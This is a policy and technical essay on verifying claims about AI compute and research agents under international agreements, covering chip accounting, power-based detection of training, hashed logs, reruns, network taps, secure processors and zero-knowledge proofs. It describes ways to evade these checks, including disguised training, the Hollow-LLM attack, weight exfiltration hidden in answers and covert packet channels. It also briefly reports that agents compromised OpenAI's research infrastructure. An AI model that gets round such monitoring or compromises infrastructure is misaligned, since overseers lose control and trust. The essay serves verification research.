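N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. In many large models, N is only a fraction of all the weights. The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each active weight requires per token. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward step, which adds 4 and brings the total to 6. Both rules leave out the extra computation needed for very long texts.

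Suppose a site has 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. Over 30 days it has 72 million chip-hours to explain. The claimant shows that serving customers took 45 million of them. It also declares that it trained a model with 10¹¹ active parameters on 5 × 10¹³ tokens, which by the first rule took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To convert that into chip-hours, Baker and colleagues suggest

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × u)

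At 50% utilisation, the training run accounts for 16.7 million chip-hours and leaves 10.3 million unexplained. If the claimant replies that its code was inefficient and ran at 35%, the run accounts for 23.8 million and leaves only 3.2 million unexplained. The two estimates differ by 7.1 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 9,900 chips running all month.

The verifier has good reason to assume high utilisation, because a claimant could otherwise finish its training quickly, report that it had gone slowly and use the spare hours in secret. But an honest laboratory with inefficient code would then appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on similar workloads elsewhere, and helping an honest claimant run its chips more efficiently if it still falls short. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology to a rival, but expect the gains to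 be limited because 50% utilisation is already common in training.

They also describe two ways to rely less on assumed utilisation. One is to estimate the operations from electricity:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

where P is the chips' power in watts at time t and η the number of operations they perform per joule of energy. Unfortunately η changes with the type of work, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. Chips in training also often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results, so they do more operations than the 6 × N × D rule predicts. Inference normally involves no such repetition, which makes this method easier to apply to it.

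The other way is to compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. A claimant might be able to imitate the pattern while doing less work, and Baker and colleagues list this as a research problem. All these methods assume that the declared job took place, which the verifier has to establish separately by rerunning parts of it or using cryptographic proofs.

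A claimant might also say that it used its AI chips for work other than AI. Baker and colleagues would be suspicious of an AI company that spent $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations. They suggest that claimants could move such work to ordinary processors.

### What is possible now

A verifier with access to a site could begin with fairly simple equipment, but the more precise methods would take years to develop.

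| Task | Possible now, with access | Needs development or new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Inspections, serial numbers, seals, cameras | Identifiers nobody can copy; chips that report their own location |
| Measure total use | Electricity meters, operators' records | Tamper-resistant sensors on racks or individual chips |
| Tell training from inference | Small trials | Methods tested on large clusters against an operator trying to cheat |
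| Confirm what a job was | Documents, interviews with staff | Secure reruns, devices that read traffic between chips, chips that log their own work |

The main advantage of sensors is that they can be added to existing machines. But keeping the margin of error small might take one sensor for every chip, which would mean millions in all. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Devices that read all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the connecting hardware.

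Security features inside the chips could give the most exact records, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would withstand a determined state. Replacing 4 million chips, roughly what Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about attaching a secure processor to each existing chip, and think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

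Nobody has tried the whole system on a working data centre. IFP recommends that the United States set up hardware testbeds and build one fully verifiable data centre. This seems sensible, since most of the open questions are about how the methods perform on real machines. Where inspectors cannot monitor a site well enough, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stayed off.

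### How many agents a cluster could run

The rule for inference also gives a rough limit on the number of research agents a site could run. The following figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The site has 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each.
- Utilisation is 20%.
- The model has 10¹¹ active parameters.
- Each agent generates 50 tokens per second.

A site of this size is realistic. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips in Texas for the main training run of GPT-6 Astra, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

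Together the chips perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the site can generate 10⁸ tokens per second, enough to run two million agents at once. That is 20 agents per chip, so 30,000 agents would need only 1,500 chips.

An agent running continuously at this speed generates about 4.3 million tokens a day. By the earlier measure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, 30,000 agents would do about 260,000 researcher-days of work every day, if they were as good as researchers. A declared limit should therefore specify whether it applies to agents, tokens or chips.

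The calculation covers only the arithmetic of generating text, and a chip may run out of memory first. It has to hold its share of the model's weights and the context of each agent it is running, which is the text the agent is working with, such as its instructions, code and earlier results. Suppose a chip has 100 gigabytes left after loading the weights, and each token of context takes up 100 kilobytes. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context then needs 10 gigabytes, so the chip can hold 10 agents instead of 20. With a million tokens of context per agent, it can hold only one.

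Speed is also a choice. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, a post on the chipmaker's own blog, reports that a fast mode generates tokens up to eight times as quickly as the standard one. A claimant could choose to run fewer, faster agents. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Agents on 100,000 chips | Chips needed for 30,000 agents |
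|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000,000 | 1,500 |
| 2% utilisation | 200,000 | 15,000 |
| 10¹² active parameters | 200,000 | 15,000 |
| 400 tokens per second per agent | 250,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 gigabytes of context per agent | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 gigabytes of context per agent | 100,000 | 30,000 |

These figures leave out the computing power agents spend on reading, which makes the estimate too high, and the time they sit idle waiting for experiments to finish, which makes it too low. A verifier could easily be wrong by a factor of ten without knowing the model's size and how the claimant runs it.

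Even a rough estimate can be enough to expose a bluff. If a claimant with 1,000 chips announces a workforce of a million agents, its model would have to be much smaller or slower than the one assumed here for the claim to be true. Accounting is much less useful for confirming a denial. If the verifier can explain 98% of the use of 100,000 chips, the remaining 2% of use could still support 40,000 agents under the original assumptions. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale use partly because smaller uses could hide within the margin of error.

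### The experiments may need far more than the agents

AI research agents also need chips to test their ideas. If 30,000 agents run on 1,500 chips, the other 98,500 provide about three chips per agent for experiments. At 40% utilisation, three chips perform about 10²⁰ FLOP in a day, enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens. That would be useful for trying out a small idea but far too little for testing one at the scale of a leading model, so the agents could easily use every chip on the site.

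A claimant could therefore truthfully say it devotes 1.5% of its chips to research agents while those agents direct the work of nearly all the rest. A verifier negotiating the wording should ask for a limit that also covers the experiments the agents start. Such a limit would be harder to check, because an experiment uses the same computing power whether a person or an agent started it. The verifier would need job records showing which of them submitted each experiment.

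States can learn little about the skill of a laboratory's agents from how much hardware, power and computation it uses, or from how long the agents run. A laboratory with better agents might even use fewer chips because it wastes less computation on bad experiments.

### Telling training from inference

Some proposed rules would restrict training but allow inference, and a verifier may hope to tell the two apart from outside by their power use. During a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

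*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this rhythm in readings from a single power meter for a whole site and tracking it as it drifts. On simulated data, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A day contains 288 such recordings, so judging each one separately would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, and it would be better to combine the recordings. Over a full day, the method caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise tested, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

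These results are encouraging for such a simple instrument, but they come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real one. Because the method detects a regular rhythm, other work with a cycle similar to that of training would also trigger it. The simulations also gave one dominant job 90% of the power for computing and treated smaller training runs as background, so thousands of research agents running small experiments, each with its own rhythm, would probably look like background too.

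Measurements on individual chips are more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. It identified training mainly from the moment when the chip updates the weights. Disguising the training lowered the detection rate in some tests. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, and a verifier would need physical access to the hardware. With 100,000 chips, a 3% error rate would mean 3,000 misclassifications, though repeated readings should reduce that number.

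Chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these readings could reveal training, using 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. According to Kimpson and colleagues' summary, accuracy was 98.2% overall but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. The method adds almost no overhead, but the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replace them with a recording from an innocent job. Gargiulo and Kulp consider this the method's main weakness, and it probably rules out relying on the method to verify a rival state's claims.

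Network traffic differs more sharply between generating tokens and training. If 128 chips each generate 1,000 tokens per second, as in the example above, at about 4 bytes per token, they send out roughly half a megabyte per second in total. Training across many such groups would require them to exchange updates for the whole model. With 10¹¹ parameters at 2 bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send at one megabyte per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour giving groups of about 128 chips fast internal connections and very slow external ones, which inspectors could enforce without reading any code.

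Better methods of distributed training reduce how much data the groups must exchange, so the limit could become less effective. More importantly, the limit would do little to stop research agents, because an agent sends and receives mostly text and a group of 128 chips is large enough for many small experiments. It would, however, hinder the large training run in which a laboratory uses its agents' discoveries.

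Traffic records could also help confirm a declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint and timestamp for everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the claimant can later show that its declared work matches these records.

Suppose accurate measurements show a site moving from 70% training and 30% inference to the reverse. The verifier can conclude that the site has less capacity left for a large training run, but not that agents have taken over the research. The claimant may have more customers, or it may be generating data for its next model. The change could even reflect restraint, because IFP's version of "pacing" would move compute away from risky research and towards inference for public use. If inference rises much faster than customer traffic, the verifier has reason to ask how the claimant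 is using inference internally.

A rise in the share of computation used for training is just as ambiguous, since a laboratory that automates its research may run many more experiments. Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, because the model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the results. The distinction between the two is already a poor guide to what a claimant is doing with research agents, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it may stop being a reliable basis for rules as more of a model's ability comes from inference and later adjustments.

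### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI's published figures show that counting only part of a laboratory's compute can be misleading. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra, then unreleased, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Heath reported in TIME that the company had paused its most advanced training and shifted resources towards safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026).

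In the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, according to OpenAI. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. A verifier watching only Astra-class models would have wrongly concluded that more than half of the activity had stopped.

The 17.2% rise in chips used for other models could offset 85% of the 59.2% fall for Astra-class models only if the other models started with almost three times as many chips. For every 1,000 chips in use before the change, the number working on Astra-class models fell from about 255 to 104, while the number working on other models rose from about 745 to 873. The total fell by only about 2%, to 977.

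OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers switching to models that the restrictions didn't cover. The restrictions did reduce work on the model they targeted, but a rival that had negotiated a limit on one named model might have gained much less than it expected.

A verifier that measured only the total would have made the opposite mistake and missed the change. Even separate figures for each model can fail to show what the work was for. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips running Astra-class experiments were testing safety and security improvements, so a verifier counting Astra's compute would have classed those tests as ordinary development. The published data also cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, so they would not show any compute that moved between that work and customer service, other research or the main training of new models.

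### Why fixed limits wear out

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models as software improves. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, though the real rate is uncertain and varies between tasks. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, then after two years a laboratory could use about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the ability that required 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty was signed.

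The same would happen to a limit on agents. If 1,500 chips can run 30,000 agents today, they could run 270,000 equally capable ones in two years. To hold the number at 30,000, the verifier would have to cut the limit to 167 chips. That is less than 0.2% of a 100,000-chip site, far too small a share for the methods described above to detect reliably. Faster chips would loosen a limit on the number of chips further, although setting the limit in FLOP would correct for that.

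If research agents work as well as their developers hope, they will also speed up this decline. Doubling the pace of software progress would turn a threefold annual improvement into a ninefold one, and the limit would then have to fall to about 19 chips after two years.

Use can grow even faster than efficiency. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson measured OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents by what an outside customer would pay for it. If use doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold in the six months between the reports that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes for cloud companies. Growth in the dollar value of use is not the same as growth in chips, and it can't stay this fast for long. But a verifier who wants to know how many agents a laboratory is running would need figures at least monthly.

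Limits on training compute also miss later improvements to a finished model, which may make it a capable research agent without another large training run. A treaty would have to count that work too, and keep revising its limits as the methods changed.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on compute is unlikely to keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that states can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They warn that it would be costly for states that needed more time to restrict the production and purchase of chips, and perhaps experiments aimed at making AI more efficient.

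## Proving what a computer ran while keeping the weights secret

After a system passes a live test, the claimant may say that the same model is now doing its research and that no person supplied the model's answers. Counting chips cannot confirm either claim. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that developers may have commercial reasons to use one version of a model for evaluations and another afterwards. A state could have strategic reasons to do the same. The verifier therefore needs evidence of what the research cluster computes, but the claimant will refuse any method that exposes the weights.

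### Fixing the files in advance

The claimant begins with commitments, which the live test also used. It runs the weights file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, and gives the string to the verifier. Changing one weight changes the whole string, and nobody can recover the weights from the string. A cheating claimant would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ files to prepare two models with the same 256-bit string, far more than any computer could try.

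The claimant should commit to the weights and the agent's code before the test, and to the logs of every instruction, output and tool result as the research proceeds. If the claimant hashes each new log entry together with the previous hash, it cannot later change or remove an entry without changing every hash after it. It should also add random characters to short entries before hashing them. Otherwise the verifier could hash likely guesses, such as "yes" and "no", and see which one matched.

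A commitment shows that a file has not changed, but not that anyone ran it. The claimant could leave the tested model on a disk and do its research with a different one. If the model keeps learning, every update produces new weights, which need a new commitment. The verifier would then need evidence that the new model came from the old one by the declared training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one way to get this evidence. The scheme divides training into blocks and hashes the data at their boundaries, so that a client can recompute chosen blocks later.

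### Rerunning a random sample

If the committed model produced an answer, running the model again on the same input should give the same answer. So the verifier can pick log entries at random and have a computer it trusts rerun them. An answer from a different model or a person should not match.

As with the chip inventory, a small random sample is enough. If a fraction p of the outputs is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

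1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the outputs are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. This holds whether the log has a million entries or a billion. If only 0.1% are false, it takes 3,200 checks to have about the same chance. The claimant must commit to all the entries before learning which ones the verifier will pick.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that the verifier needs about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 10¹¹ active parameters and 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each. One of the AI chips assumed in the previous section could do this in under three hours at 40% utilisation. A verifier who distrusts all AI chips could use ordinary server processors, which by Cankaya's figures would take roughly 30 processors running for a day, or nearly 3,000 for 32,000 texts of 100,000 tokens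 each. Even the larger number would cost very little compared with the cluster being checked.

Random sampling is good at catching a claimant that cheats often, but a person may need to step in only rarely to make a difference. Suppose the agents produce 10 million outputs in a month, and a researcher secretly writes 20 of them, each telling the agents which line of work to abandon. Checking 3,200 outputs at random would have about a 0.6% chance of finding any of the 20. The verifier should therefore concentrate on the decisions where a little help matters most, such as choosing a question or changing the plan. If the 20 outputs were among 2,000 such decisions, 300 random checks of those decisions would have at least a 95% chance of finding one or more.

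### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000. If it then adds another 4, it gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips do billions of such additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

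The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks next when two are almost tied, and the rest of the text may then diverge. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same model on the same input produced 80 different texts, even though the model was set to always choose its most likely token. A verifier who required identical text would often accuse honest claimants.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that allows for this. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting value called a seed determines the random numbers, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. The total for token i is

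zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, gᵢ the random number and T the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. At each position in the text, the verifier calculates the totals and measures how far the claimant's token falls below the highest. If the verifier's best token has a total of 7.31 and the claimant's token has 7.30, rounding could explain the gap. If the claimant's token has 2.10, rounding almost certainly cannot. The check averages these gaps over many tokens. It also runs faster than the original inference, since the verifier already has the finished text and can process all of it at once.

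Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each set-up. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. To imitate a cheating provider, they replaced the model with a compressed copy that stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. With 300 tokens, the check scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means it perfectly separates honest runs from altered ones. Smaller changes to the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version of the check could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the honest runs came from a mix of chips, but it could when both sides used the same equipment.

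A different model, or a person writing the text, should be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the same model, although the experiments did not include human text. One version of the check compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy, but it would miss human-written text, because a claimant could run a person's answer through the genuine model and submit genuine records. To check the claim that no person supplied the answers, the verifier needs the version based on tokens and seeds. The claimant also must not choose the seeds alone, because it could try many and keep the one that gave the text it wanted.

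Any tolerance for rounding can also be abused. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who smuggles weights out of a server by hiding them in small variations in ordinary answers. Checking limits how much the attacker can hide, but cannot reduce it to zero while some mismatches are accepted.

Cankaya's 2026 work tries to remove the tolerance. He found that most differences that look random are deterministic, and that a verifier can reproduce an output down to the last bit if the claimant records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model between chips, the software versions and how many requests it processed together. His program imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In one test on a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched all 71 million intermediate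 numbers it checked.

These results cover inference only. Training often uses operations whose order is unpredictable, as did one of the larger models that Cankaya tested. Developers can choose software that always adds numbers in the same order, and a treaty could require them to. An early version of such software made inference about 20% slower, but the Chinese company DeepSeek says that the version in its V4 model adds very little overhead.

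### Recording what goes in and out

Rerunning the model on a recorded input shows that it would give the recorded answer, but not that the log is complete or that the input did not give away the solution. A researcher could solve a problem and tell the model, "Reply with the following proof." The model would do so, and the rerun would match. The verifier therefore needs an input record that the claimant cannot edit.

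Network taps could provide it. A tap is a device on a cable that copies the traffic passing through. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, proposes putting taps on every link between the research cluster and the outside world. A check of one answer would go like this:

1. **Record.** The tap hashes everything that enters or leaves the cluster and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the claimant a copy of what the tap sends, so it can confirm that no secrets are going out.
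2. **Store.** The claimant keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which instruction or answer.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier picks some hashes at random and the claimant produces the matching data. If the data is missing or has the wrong hash, the claimant fails.
4. **Rerun.** An isolated set of computers loads the committed model and repeats the calculation. A mismatch could mean cheating, a wrong setting or a fault, so it leads to an investigation.
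5. **Release.** Computers belonging to the different sides compare their results. If they agree, the verifier learns whether the sample passed and little else. If they disagree, nothing leaves and both sides investigate.

During the rerun, software could also check the sampled instructions for signs of human help. This is the hardest part to automate, because an instruction such as "try a smaller learning rate" might be routine supervision or the idea that made the project succeed. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as help, as in a live test.

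Taps at the boundary are cheap because relatively little data crosses it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts their cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips inside would cost an estimated 0.2–1.5%, or $20–150 million, and would probably have to rely on samples. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device for AI data centres in a few months.

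The taps would miss anything that bypassed the cables, such as answers sent by radio or typed by a person inside the building, so the verifier would also need guards, cameras and sensors. Even on a tapped cable, a sender can hide a message in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. To prevent this, the proposed devices would rewrite those parts and change the packets' timing.

Research agents are harder to verify because much of what they read comes from their own experiments, which run inside the cluster and whose results may never cross its boundary. The tap would not detect an insider who replaced an experiment's result with a helpful hint. The verifier would also have to rerun some of the experiments, many of which involve training, which is harder to reproduce exactly.

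### A cluster both sides can trust

Someone has to run the claimant's secret model on equipment whose results the verifier trusts. The claimant fears that the verifier's computers would copy the weights, while the verifier fears that the claimant's computers would report a pass regardless of the actual result. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Cankaya would instead place three small clusters inside the claimant's own site, each cut off from all networks. The claimant would trust one, the verifier another and a third party the last. All three would get the same data and would have to produce the same result before anything left the room. The installation might fit in three server racks, which guards can watch far more closely than a building full of chips.

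The verifier doesn't have to trust its own AI chips either. It can use a very simple computer to give them the input but not the claimed answer, so that a compromised chip can't repeat the answer without doing the calculation. The simple computer then compares the chips' result with the claimed answer.

This arrangement can still leak a little information. A compromised machine could send its owner a one-bit signal by producing a different output from the others, so the two sides would need to limit how many faults they tolerate. The arrangement's security also depends on the three clusters having different weaknesses, which is hard to ensure when a few companies make most of the world's AI chips.

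### Secure processors

With a secure processor, the verifier could rely on a signed statement from the chip, called an attestation, instead of reruns. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip loads the software and the model into protected memory, hashes them and signs the hashes with its key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the model's hash with the claimant's commitment. If the two match, the tested model is the one in the chip's memory.

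Recent Nvidia chips already have such features, which cloud companies use to assure customers that nobody is reading their data. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers discussed the limits of these features at a workshop that the safety group FAR.AI helped organise. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current versions are generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and give little protection against skilled physical attacks.

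In a dispute between rival states, the larger problem is trusting the manufacturer. Attestation depends on the keys staying secret, and a government might get them by pressuring a company or tampering with the chips. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any visible circuits. No accepted method can prove that a complex chip is free of such flaws, and three decades of work on information barriers for nuclear warheads have produced mutual trust only in very simple electronics. Harack considers the existing technology good enough for commercial models but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it against the United States or China.

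Attestation also does not show where the inputs came from. A genuine chip running the genuine model would process a researcher's hint like any other text, so the verifier would still need the taps or some other record of instructions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the claimant show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The verifier sees the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), the commitment to its weights, a question and an answer, but not the weights themselves. The claimant's computer produces a short proof, and the verifier's software accepts or rejects it. An accepted proof shows that weights matching the commitment produce that answer to that question. Neither side needs to trust the other's hardware.

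The mathematics relies on random checks. The software translates the whole calculation into polynomials, so that any error produces a different polynomial from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the verifier tests one point chosen at random from 10¹⁸, the probability of missing a false calculation is at most 10⁶/10¹⁸, or one in a trillion. Other cryptographic steps let the claimant answer the check without revealing the weights.

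The drawback is that these proofs take a long time to make. Published times include about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and roughly 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days, although proving the finished text in a single pass might take far less. The proof itself is only about 200 kilobytes.

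These times are falling. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that, according to its developers, can support a model with 671 billion parameters. The size of the proof and the time to check it stay constant, which helps the verifier but doesn't show how long the claimant would need to produce the proof. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's calculation layer by layer, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the approach to training. The organisers of the May workshop thought real-time proofs for leading models were becoming plausible within a few years.

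A claimant would need to prove only some of its answers. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits randomly selected requests and requires a proof of how far the answers depart from the claimed model. It avoids the rounding problem because it doesn't require a proof of exact execution. Random selection is probably the only practical way to use these proofs on a research cluster soon.

A valid proof can still mislead a verifier who infers more than it proves. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how to hide a small model inside a large one. Most of the large model's weights do nothing, so the owner can calculate the answers with the small model and still produce valid proofs for the large one.

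This trick could defeat compute accounting, although it would not break the link between the model that passed the test and the one doing research. By the rule in the previous section, a model with 10¹² active parameters needs ten times as many operations per token as one with 10¹¹. A claimant that declared the larger model but ran the smaller one could appear to account for all its chip-hours while using 90% of them for something else. A verifier could catch this by measuring how long the declared model takes to run, or by having a trusted cluster inspect the weights.

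### Secret questions for a secret model

The claim begins with a test, in which the verifier also has secrets. It may want to reuse its questions, and some of them, such as those about weapons, may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They found that existing arrangements for outside evaluation rarely protect the evaluator. When an evaluator sends questions to a model on a company's servers, the company can record them.

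Secure processors allow a test that keeps the claimant's weights and the verifier's questions secret. The two sides first read and approve the testing program. The claimant then supplies its weights and the verifier its questions, both encrypted. The two sides release the keys only after the chip attests to both that it is running the approved program. The program asks the questions, marks the answers, and outputs a score and the hash of the model. The verifier can compare this hash with the one from the research cluster.

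A score reveals very little about the weights, since a total between 0 and 500 carries about nine bits, while a file of 10¹¹ weights holds over a trillion. But the program has to mark the answers by itself, which suits questions with checkable answers. Open-ended research needs expert judges, and the claimant would have to let them read at least the finished work.

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried a version of this. According to Harack, they showed that several organisations could jointly inspect code and then run it on private data from each of them. He believes the approach could work at scale today. But the participants wanted the pilot to succeed, and nobody has reported such a test between organisations trying to cheat or steal from each other.

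### Prototypes in 2026

Two small companies are building parts of these systems, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. This is the closest existing project to the procedure described above. Amodo says it is also working on ways to verifiably wipe a machine's memory, which would help show that no second model was stored there.

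Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed with 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. According to Lucid, it will test claims about where the chips are, what kind of job they are running and which model they have loaded. One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10%. The institute controls the attempts to break the system, does not show Lucid its plans in advance and will publish the failures as well as the successes. This independence makes the future results more credible than a company's own demonstration.

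Lucid's first design would help with half of the example claim, because attestation could show that the tested model is the one on the research machines. But the system keeps measurements of network traffic rather than its contents, so a verifier could not later check whether a researcher had dictated a particular answer. Lucid says it also plans to develop prototypes for recomputation.

Both projects are very small compared with the site in the previous section, which had 100,000 chips, over 6,000 times as many as Lucid's testbed. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved scaling up and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also cites a progress report by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for recomputation had advanced significantly, but that work on securing the computers that run them, installing taps and physical security was all behind schedule. Attempts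 to break a recomputation system had not begun. There is therefore good evidence that the methods can catch errors and careless substitutions, but almost none about how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expected that it would remain possible to circumvent the technical methods until researchers had made much more progress.

### What a perfect record leaves open

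Even if the hashes match, every sampled answer reruns exactly, and the taps show no human instructions after the start of the project, people could have supplied the answers before the record began. A team might solve a problem in the spring, put the solution into the training data, commit to the new weights in June, and give the model the problem in July. The model would then produce the solution without any further help, and the whole record would be genuine.

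In a live test, the verifier can prevent this by writing new questions after the claimant has committed to the weights, but it can't choose the problems that come up in the claimant's everyday research. The best substitute is to sample how the agents dealt with problems that arose after the commitment, such as an unexpected failure in last week's training run. The claimant might still have caused the failure on purpose.

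The record also does not show whether the work was difficult. Agents could rerun a standard experiment a million times with slightly different settings, and every hash and proof would still be valid. The record does not cover machines outside the monitored cluster, so it cannot confirm a state's denial.

Software can compare an answer with the one produced by a rerun, but judging whether the answer is valuable requires an expert with access to the research. The claimant may consider that research almost as secret as the weights.

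## Access for outside evaluators

An expert has to read some of the research a laboratory's agents produce to judge whether it is valuable. In September 2026 leading AI companies promised to allow this by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's. The first evaluators had started work by early December, on terms that varied considerably between companies.

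### From a customer's account to a desk in the building

Embedded work is the deepest of four kinds of access for outside evaluators. The four kinds differ in which parts of a claim evaluators can test and what the claimant has to reveal.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | What it can test | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The released model | Whether that model can do set research tasks | Nothing new |
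| Special interface | Unreleased or unfinished models, sometimes with their raw reasoning | Whether those models can do the tasks | Abilities the claimant has not announced; reasoning a rival could imitate |
| Documents and interviews | Internal reports, written answers, chosen staff | Human help, scale of use and effect on progress, as far as the claimant's account is honest | Compute figures, plans, some results |
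| Embedded | Logs, training runs, internal tools, staff | Human help and scale of use; effect on progress, less reliably | Nearly everything except a copy of the weights |

Special interfaces for outside evaluators are now fairly common. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. The company told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. But OpenAI chooses which models to show, so this access does little to verify a denial of capability.

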